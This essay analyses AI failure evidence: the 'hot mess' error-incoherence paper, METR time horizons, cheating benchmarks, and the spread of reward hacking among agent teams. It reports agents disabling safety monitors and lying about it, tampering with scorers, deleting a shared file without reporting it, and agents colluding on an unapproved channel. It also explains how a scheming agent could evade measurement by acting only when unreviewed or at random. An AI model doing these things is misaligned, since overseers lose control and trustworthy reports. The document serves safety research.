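OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. It is now developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. One approach would be to repeat the second job many times, sometimes with a safety monitor missing from the model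 code and sometimes with a harmless usage counter missing. If agents removed both equally often, they would be copying too literally. If they removed the monitor more often, or lied about it more often, evasion would be the more likely explanation.

### The critics' original list

The failures that started the debate meet this test less well than the recent ones do. The table applies the test to the best-known examples, using the developer's wishes instead of the user's where the two conflict.

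| Failure | Could it have done what people wanted? | Could it tell what they wanted? | Sign of another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ranks 47 above 64 | Apparently not | Yes | None |
| Galactica invents papers | Doubtful | Doubtful | None |
| ChatGPT invents *Varghese* | Perhaps, by abstaining | Perhaps | None |
| Bing Chat threatens users | Yes | Unclear | Weak |
| Grok praises Hitler | Yes | Unclear | None |
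| ChatGPT explains hotwiring in base64 | Yes | Probably | None |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Yes | Probably | Possibly users' approval |

Only the last two examples come close to meeting the Codex definition. The jailbreak served the user's goal, not one of the model's own, and GPT-4o's training had rewarded its flattery.

Bing Chat and Grok are uncertain cases because their developers had done so little to make clear what they wanted the models to do. Bing Chat's insistence that Kevin Roose leave his wife is only weak evidence that it was persistently pursuing a goal, since a model that copies the tone of a conversation would produce the same messages.

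Invented facts are the largest group on the critics' list. They are also the hardest to classify as failing at the right goal or succeeding at the wrong one, because outsiders seldom know whether the model had a usable signal of uncertainty. Even a model that has such a signal and still makes up a birthday is pursuing no goal beyond an answer that looks complete.

Most of the original list is therefore poor evidence for the fourth step of the safety researchers' argument, that the weakness will carry over to more capable systems. The false labels, the broken promises and the attack on Hugging Face are better evidence, because each required an ability that weaker models lack or use less well. For many of the older examples, we will not learn whether the model failed at the right goal or succeeded at the wrong one. Finding out would require running the same model again with one detail changed,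 and OpenAI and Microsoft no longer offer the versions of ChatGPT and Bing Chat that were in the news.

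## Whether model errors are scattered or systematic

Researchers can also test whether a model's errors are systematic by running it repeatedly with nothing changed. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while an erratic one should fail in different ways, or only on some attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to study which kind of failure to expect as models become more capable and take on longer tasks. They found that models fail less consistently the longer they reason, and inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine pursuing a plan of its own.

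### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) first proposed the idea in a blog post while at Google Brain. He later co-wrote the 2026 paper at Anthropic. He noted that the usual argument about misaligned superintelligence assumes that a more intelligent machine will also be more coherent, meaning it will steadily pursue one well-defined goal. He doubted this because people are the most intelligent animals yet constantly undermine their own plans. His "hot mess theory", named after slang for a chaotic person, is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

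Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey. Four volunteers listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. He did not tell any of them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

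He called this a pilot study, and its results are tentative. The raters were researchers he knew personally, and they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of plans. He suggested that a crow might be as single-minded as a sea anemone, but that people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

Even if the theory is true, a less coherent system is not necessarily weaker. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effective ability of 5, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only a fifth has 20. A commenter in the forum thread *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly objected that the theory is reassuring only if an agent has to be more coherent than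 its victims to harm them. In *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, Jakub thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has over its surroundings.

### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a calculation that splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

For a task that a model either passes or fails, score each failed run 1 and each successful run 0. The bias is the average score, which shows how far the model's typical result is from a perfect 0. The variance shows how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

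error-incoherence = variance / error.

It runs from 0, when every error is systematic, to 1, when every error is scattered.

Suppose Model A fails the same 10% of tasks on every run and passes the rest. On each task it fails, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Averaged over all tasks, its bias² and error are both 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B fails each task on 10% of runs. Its bias on each task is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its error is also 0.10, but its error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9.

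Both models would score 90% on an ordinary benchmark, but only Model A's users can learn which tasks to avoid. Model B's users can instead run a task three times and take the majority result. This cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8% if the runs are independent, but it would not reduce Model A's errors.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025. They used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects; SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks; and questions about safety, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set.

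In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected, with two possible answers, and switched between them on almost every attempt. Someone who asked only once could therefore have reported either that it had a survival instinct or that it didn't.

Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. In contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of confusion rather than a cause of it.

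Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models also became less consistent with size on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on MMLU.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. The danger in the classic theory of AI risk is the reverse, that a system becomes good at pursuing goals before it has acquired the right one.

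The researchers illustrate an industrial accident with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, greater ability should make a model's errors less scattered, so that it dependably does what was rewarded. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and on choosing what to reward. GPT-4o's flattery and the guessing behind many hallucinations fit this account, because both followed from what developers had rewarded.

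### Rare errors, ignorance and hard questions

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, argued that the measure has little to do with whether a powerful AI would be dangerous. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error would be variance, but it could still have harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goals the model pursued would differ between copies and over time.

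Algebra supports RobertM's point. If a model fails a pass-or-fail task with probability *q*, its bias² is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its error-incoherence on that task is 1 − *q*. A task that it fails once in a thousand runs scores 0.999, whatever caused the failure. For a single task, the measure therefore gives no information beyond the failure rate. Across many tasks, it also shows whether the failures are concentrated on some of them, as Model A's are.

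Systematic errors often come from ignorance. RobertM objected that the small networks in the experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they tended to aim at something else. Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by the distinction, but it matters for the argument about control. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time makes a systematic error without pursuing any goal. Ignorance can also produce scattered errors, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Splitting error into bias and variance therefore doesn't separate capability failures from control failures.

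Multiple-choice questions raise a further problem, because Hägele and colleagues used a different, logarithmic formula for them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that when a model gives a single letter as its answer and its most frequent answer is correct, this formula counts all its error as variance, however rarely it gives another answer. When the most frequent answer is wrong, bias² is roughly proportional to that answer's share of the attempts minus the correct answer's share. Variance is proportional to the share of attempts that give any answer other than the most frequent one.

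Suppose a small model picks one wrong option in 50% of attempts and the correct option in 20%. Its bias² is proportional to 0.3 and its variance to 0.5, so its error-incoherence is about 0.63. A larger model picks the correct option in 50% of attempts and other options in the rest. Its error-incoherence is 1, even though it is more accurate and gives its most common answer as often as the small model does. On hard questions, some of the apparent rise in error-incoherence with model size could come from larger models' most common answers being correct where smaller models' are wrong.

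This problem affects comparisons between open models of different sizes more than the main finding about length. For the main results on Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's models, the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter. They found broadly similar patterns with a second formula, and SWE-bench had no multiple-choice questions.

Longer attempts at a question may scatter more because of what the question allows, in which case the finding about length would be weak evidence about the model. Comparing attempts at the same question keeps its difficulty constant, but a long chain of reasoning may lead plausibly to more of the available answers than a short one can. A commenter on RobertM's post thought the basic result was obvious because harder tasks cause more slips. That would follow if consistent errors stayed constant, but harder tasks can also include more problems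 that a model always fails.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation only works when the right answer is known. Researchers can check a multiple-choice answer or run a software test, but there is no agreed answer key for a month of work on a new drug. Most of the test questions also gave a model nothing to gain by answering wrongly. A model with a hidden goal would have no reason to act on it while answering a chemistry question, so its errors there would mostly be unintentional.

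### A system that seldom misbehaves

RobertM complained that the paper assumed away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Whether a schemer shows up as bias depends on how researchers group the runs.

An agent that repairs software might deliberately add a backdoor whenever its records show that nobody will review the work, which happens in one run out of a thousand. Researchers who treated all thousand runs as repetitions of one task would calculate an error-incoherence of 0.999 and conclude that the fault was almost entirely scattered. If they sorted the runs by whether a review was due, they would find that the agent added the backdoor only when no review was due, and did so every time. The error-incoherence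 would then be 0. With only 30 runs, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing the fault.

Sohl-Dickstein's answer works once the runs are sorted, but the researchers would have to suspect the trigger before they could sort by it. Sorting would not help if the agent chose at random when to act. Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is often the best strategy in games. A football player who always aims penalties at the same corner will soon miss, and a saboteur who kept a fixed schedule would be easy to catch. An agent that competently pursues a goal can therefore behave differently from run to run.

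The staged tests by Lynch and colleagues contain a milder example. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a training job in 19 of its 20 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.05. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one of its 20, which gives 0.95. The scores correctly show that Kimi did this much less often, but they don't show whether its one concealed intervention was purposeful. To find out, researchers would have to read the run and see whether the model adapted when something got in its way, or repeat the scenario with the motive removed.

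Lynch and colleagues tested whether Claude Mythos Preview's labelling errors depended on the consequences described in the prompt. The errors might have looked like ordinary inconsistency if the researchers had used only the prompt that mentioned no consequences. But they were far more common when the prompt said that correct labels would lead the developer to train away refusals, so much of the variation had a cause that researchers could identify and change.

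### What the researchers conceded

One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post and agreed with some of the criticism. The author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested a more precise name, "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper had not measured how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run were consistent with each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

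*From drift to hot mess failures* describes people arguing past each other because the word "coherence" had several meanings, including two that error-incoherence does not measure. One is how well the parts of a system work together. A commenter on RobertM's post used this sense in observing that Google is probably less coherent as an organisation than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. The other is keeping to one plan, which an agent can do for a whole day even if another copy of it would have chosen a different plan.

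The team had put together the blog post accompanying the paper hastily, and Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for it and said it was his fault. The revised post says "error incoherence" where the original often said just "incoherence", and it explains that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not their number. Where the original claimed that greater scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", the revision says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. It also calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

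The revised post also replaces a warning that incoherent AI is not safe AI with a paragraph on the need for known right answers. This is a pity, because the warning was correct and readers could easily take the remaining text as reassurance. The caption of one chart still says that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors, although the text beside it describes the relationship as inconsistent.

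Sohl-Dickstein continued to defend the paper. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends found in small models have often held in much larger ones. That is a good reason to measure such trends, but the trend with model size was the paper's weakest result. Its best-supported trend, with length, came from models that developers had not trained for the day-long tasks that agents now attempt.

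The paper also argues that systems which act as optimizers of a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so getting one should take considerable effort. RobertM replied, using a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems which produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet developers build them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, because every useful property takes work. But then the argument can't show that coherent pursuit of goals is unlikely, since companies are working hard to build agents that finish long projects. Arvan's claim that misaligned rules must be more probable because there are more of them has the same weakness.

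David Johnston, another commenter, offered a more modest defence. If a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, its failures there should be consistent, because it will competently pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level failed in this way. If failures in new situations are mostly scattered, that is some evidence against this worry. Johnston thought the paper's evidence pointed in that direction but was extremely weak, which seems fair.

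### What scattered errors mean for the dispute

The result makes it less likely that AI systems will permanently seize power, but it doesn't make them easier to control. Seizing power would probably require many copies of a system to work towards the same end for a long time, and scattered errors would tend to cancel out. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system that was scheming might seem cooperative until it turned on people. If he is right, developers will get plenty of practice on small failures, which makes MIRI's worry about having to succeed on the "first critical try" less serious.

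A developer who can't predict which of the next hundred runs will go wrong doesn't control the system in those runs, whether or not the failures serve a common goal. Model B's failures are hard to classify. It passes every task on 90% of runs, so it is able to do them all, and on a literal reading its failures on the other runs are control failures. But a basketball player who misses one free throw in ten isn't disobeying the coach, and reliability is a skill that training can improve.

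The findings partly support Gary Marcus's 2022 prediction that people would struggle to tell in advance when a model would fail. The trend with length also fits Yann LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate over long answers, though error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how fast the total grows. Neither can infer that the fault is permanent, because when Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers.

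Scattered errors would most support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for layers of ordinary safeguards, because such errors resemble the industrial accidents that safety engineering was developed to prevent. If two automated reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, the second reviewer doesn't help. Even with scattered errors, someone must be able to intervene before the damage is done. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records in one run out of a hundred, the other 99 runs don't undo the loss.

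The evidence gives less support to the view that models are already fairly easy to steer. Belrose and Pope could cite the small networks, which learned the right objective first, but those networks only imitated correct examples and had nothing to gain by pursuing a different objective. When models have a reason to deviate, their failures can be systematic. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it expected a reward for doing so, and Greenblatt's agents consistently made their work look more complete than it was.

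Hägele and colleagues also ran each model separately, whereas developers now often run agents in teams that can see one another's work. One agent's stray decision can then influence the others, so errors that would look scattered across separate runs can spread through a team. An OpenAI agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

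## Whether falling error rates weaken the argument

Scattered errors do little harm in a short answer, but a long task gives a model many more chances to make one. Yann LeCun turned this into an argument against language models. The slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture suppose that every token a model writes has the same small probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then acceptable with probability

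(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 1%, a model's chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps and to 37% at 100. If *e* is 0.1%, it falls to one half at about 693 steps. However small *e* is, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong, and LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but in real work they often are neither. An agent that runs its tests after every change can find and fix mistakes. If it fixes nine in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693, though the model makes mistakes as often as before. Tokens are also a poor unit for *n*. Most words in an answer have harmless substitutes, so a thousand-word report may contain only a few dozen choices that could ruin it.

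If LeCun were right, nobody could trust a language model with a long task, but no language model could carry out a long harmful plan either. Falling error rates therefore count against both the critics' argument that the design is hopeless and the argument that there is no need to worry because the models are too incompetent to be dangerous.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures almost exactly what LeCun said could not improve much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the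 model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023.

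Under LeCun's formula, a horizon 27 times longer means that fatal errors per hour of work fell by a factor of about 27. Developers achieved this with models that still produce text one token at a time. LeCun could reply that training models to reason at length and check their work amounts to a redesign, but he called for a different one. Although his formula is still mathematically correct, this improvement is evidence against his prediction that the problem could not be fixed.

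The philosopher Toby Ord put the formula to better use in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord noticed that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. A model's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and it determines the model's horizon at every other success rate. The model can complete tasks about a third as long with 80% reliability, and about one-seventieth as long with 99% reliability. If this held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of nearly nine hours but 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. The 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace.

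That gap matters because succeeding half the time is a very low standard for anything dangerous. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

Ord's constant risk describes the average over many tasks better than it describes any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every task were a coin toss, all six runs would succeed on only about one task in 64.

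GPT-5's failures on these tasks were therefore mostly systematic. If it passed the mixed third half the time, variance would account for only about a sixth of its total error, an error-incoherence of 0.17. Ignorance also produces systematic errors, so these failures don't show that GPT-5 was pursuing a different goal.

### How far to trust the trend

The pace of improvement is better established than any single time horizon. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that the best models could not do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take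 humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the earlier part of the trend less impressive, but recent models have been improving well beyond 30 minutes.

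It is less clear whether the gains extend to work that a program cannot check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic scoring makes reinforcement learning easier, so progress should be fastest on tasks that a program can check. Developers can also spot and correct a model's failures most easily on those tasks.

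Models have shorter time horizons on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with internal data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the models look worse. A large gap is still plausible, because colleagues give vaguer instructions than benchmark designers do.

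Accuracy can also improve faster than reliability. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks. They scored reliability separately from accuracy, using measures such as whether a model gives the same result on repeated runs and handles small changes in wording. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study came out early in 2026, so it doesn't cover the models behind the latest horizons.

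A falling error rate may even hide misconduct, because a benchmark can count a successful cheat as a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had the records of 1,518 runs individually audited. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. More than a third of the apparent successes were therefore control failures, or at least reward hacking. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records examined. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cheating and rescores the runs it catches, so this problem should affect its time horizons less.

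### The Sydneys that never came

Bing Chat's threats in February 2023 persuaded many people that large models were hard to align. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that anyone who drew this conclusion should also take into account all the later chatbots that made no such threats. He complained that some people "want to have things both ways", learning a great deal from alignment failures and nothing from alignment successes.

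Suppose that in January 2023 someone thought two views equally likely. On the pessimistic view, developers cannot steer large models, and each major release has a 30% chance of a public breakdown like Sydney's. On the optimistic view, developers mostly can steer them, and the chance of a breakdown is 10%. Sydney's breakdown was three times as likely on the pessimistic view, so by Bayes' rule this person should have raised their probability for that view from 50% to 75%.

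A release without such a breakdown has a probability of 70% on the pessimistic view and 90% on the optimistic one, so it multiplies the odds of the pessimistic view by 7/9. Four such releases lower the probability of the pessimistic view from 75% to 52%, and ten lower it to 20%. Sydney's breakdown shifts the odds more than one quiet release does because it was more surprising, but someone who ignored the quiet releases would still be at 75%.

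The result depends on the wide gap between the two chances of a quiet release, 70% and 90%, and the real gap is probably narrower. Since Sydney embarrassed Microsoft in public, developers have had a strong incentive to look for hostile chatbots before launch and train the hostility away. A quiet release is then likely on either view, with a probability of, say, 95% if developers cannot steer models in general and 98% if they can. Ten quiet releases would lower the probability of the pessimistic view only from 75% to 69%. Because developers select against visible failures, the absence of such failures is a poor guide to whether models have hidden ones.

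However, anyone who argues that developers removed Sydney's faults because they had seen them must concede that developers can remove at least some of the faults they see. Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" about Sydney was that such behaviour would be harder to remove from larger models, and the quiet releases are evidence against that. The pessimistic view must therefore be limited to failures that appear only when nobody is looking or that nobody would recognise.

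That narrower view can still lose support, but only when a search that could have found a hidden fault finds none. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a model has a hidden fault, and researchers run an audit that would catch it half the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the odds halve and the probability of a fault drops from 75% to 60%. One such audit is stronger evidence than the ten quiet releases. It is hard to know how often an audit would catch a fault, but researchers can estimate this by planting faults in test models and having auditors look for them without knowing what was planted.

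Seven months after Carlsmith spoke, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by his own rule people must count that too. Lesser failures are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one. The collection shows that visible failures continue, but it can't show whether they have become more or less frequent per use.

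### Average and worst-case reliability

Customers mostly care about how often a product fails in ordinary use, but the safety researchers' argument depends on the worst case, because it concerns systems in which a single failure could be disastrous.

A very low average error rate can still leave many failures. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If each has one exchange a week and one exchange in a million goes badly wrong, there will be 1,200 bad exchanges every week. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm a bad exchange can do. A society can live with that many rude answers, but it might not survive that many capable attempts to help somebody build a biological weapon.

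LeCun's formula fits this problem better than it fits a long answer, because nobody can go back and repair a catastrophe. If each high-stakes decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and AI systems make a million such decisions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37%, the same as the chance of completing 100 steps without error at an error rate of 1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold doesn't help if companies also give the systems ten times as many such decisions. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Even if the systems became ten times safer every year, that would take at least six years.

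Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. If testers see no failure in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure, drawn from the situations in which the system will be used, and they would have to start again for the next model. As error rates fall, ordinary testing therefore becomes less able to show whether they are low enough.

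Carlsmith thinks many pessimists set the wrong standard here. He accepts that an AI will probably behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't follow that it will do so on the inputs that matter, or that the strange behavior will involve seizing power. He also doesn't think anyone has shown that small imperfections in an AI's motives must stop it from accepting correction. In one of his comparisons, someone alters a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. That alone is a poor reason to expect the classifier to mislabel unaltered pictures of gorillas.

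Falling error rates weaken the argument as long as the bad inputs turn up by chance. If one input in a billion would make an agent destroy a company's records, and only one situation in a thousand gives it access to such records, the two will seldom coincide. This reasoning fails when somebody is searching for the bad input, as jailbreakers do. It also fails if the system chooses when to misbehave, because a system with a concealed goal would act exactly when it had access and nobody was watching. The average error rate would then be a very poor estimate of the error rate on those occasions.

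How much the worst case matters also depends on whether people can recover from it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". In remarks quoted by Transformer, he argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. If so, developers can learn from each failure, and the average error rate is a reasonable guide to progress. Dario Amodei expects less continuity. He has written that trouble seems particularly likely when AI systems go from less to more powerful than people, because they then have many more ways to hide what they do. Error rates measured before that point would not show which of them is right.

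### What separates 0.8% from 62.8%

The clearest recent comparison of how often agents break the rules comes from the security company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating in this test also includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the task set.

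| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A model's average can hide a fault confined to one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Small differences in the table also mean little, given that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error cannot explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

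One explanation is that less capable models misbehave more. A weak model may cheat because it can't finish the task honestly, or delete a shared file because it fails to work out who is using it. The ranking gives this some support, since the open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones in general ability, and newer models from both Anthropic and Google did better than older ones. But the newer models have also had newer safety training, so their improvement could come from either capability or training.

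The other explanation is that some developers tried harder, or knew better what to try. Faisal reports that the models rank differently on indirect prompt injection than on cheating, with Google's newest models among the strongest against injection. If general ability produced good conduct, the same models should lead on both tests. The difference could arise if a developer had worked harder on injected instructions than on cheating. UK AISI similarly found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

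Effort therefore probably explains much of the spread, though Gray Swan's published averages cannot show how much. Researchers could plot cheating against a general measure of ability for all 20 models and measure how far each falls from the trend line. Better still, they could compare models only on scenarios that each can finish honestly when someone watches every step, since inability would not explain cheating on those.

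The low scores weaken the claim that current methods do not steer models, at least for the kinds of cheating that developers look for on ordinary tasks. They also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since regulators could reasonably ask why one company sells an agent that cheats in half its runs when another has nearly eliminated cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the low scores more credible. It funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

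Good conduct on Gray Swan's tasks may not carry over to other tasks. In UK AISI's simulations, a slightly earlier version of Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors, though the product's cyber filters were off. In the experiment by Kouremetis, a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, with a list of forbidden methods, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so clear instructions evidently help. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Switching to another method when one is blocked is one sign that a model is pursuing the reward rather than just making mistakes.

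### When one failure leads to another

Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% describes agents working for a user, but companies increasingly run agents in large teams. If each of 256 agents has an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 92%. A single cheat would matter little unless it spread to other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

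Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

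These agents knew that the team accepted any work that passed visible tests, which encouraged cheating from the start. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. The results therefore don't show how often agents in ordinary teams would cheat, but the effect of exposure to cheating is clear because Vaid varied what the agents saw. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used an unapproved bulletin board to exchange more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

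A low error rate measured one agent at a time gives only an upper limit on a team's safety, because the agents' errors are not independent. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says that alignment research has to move beyond a single model in an isolated conversation to systems with vast numbers of agents. Vaid's results suggest that a reviewer that rejects a cheat should also remove it from the shared record before other agents can copy it.

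### What a more dependable system changes

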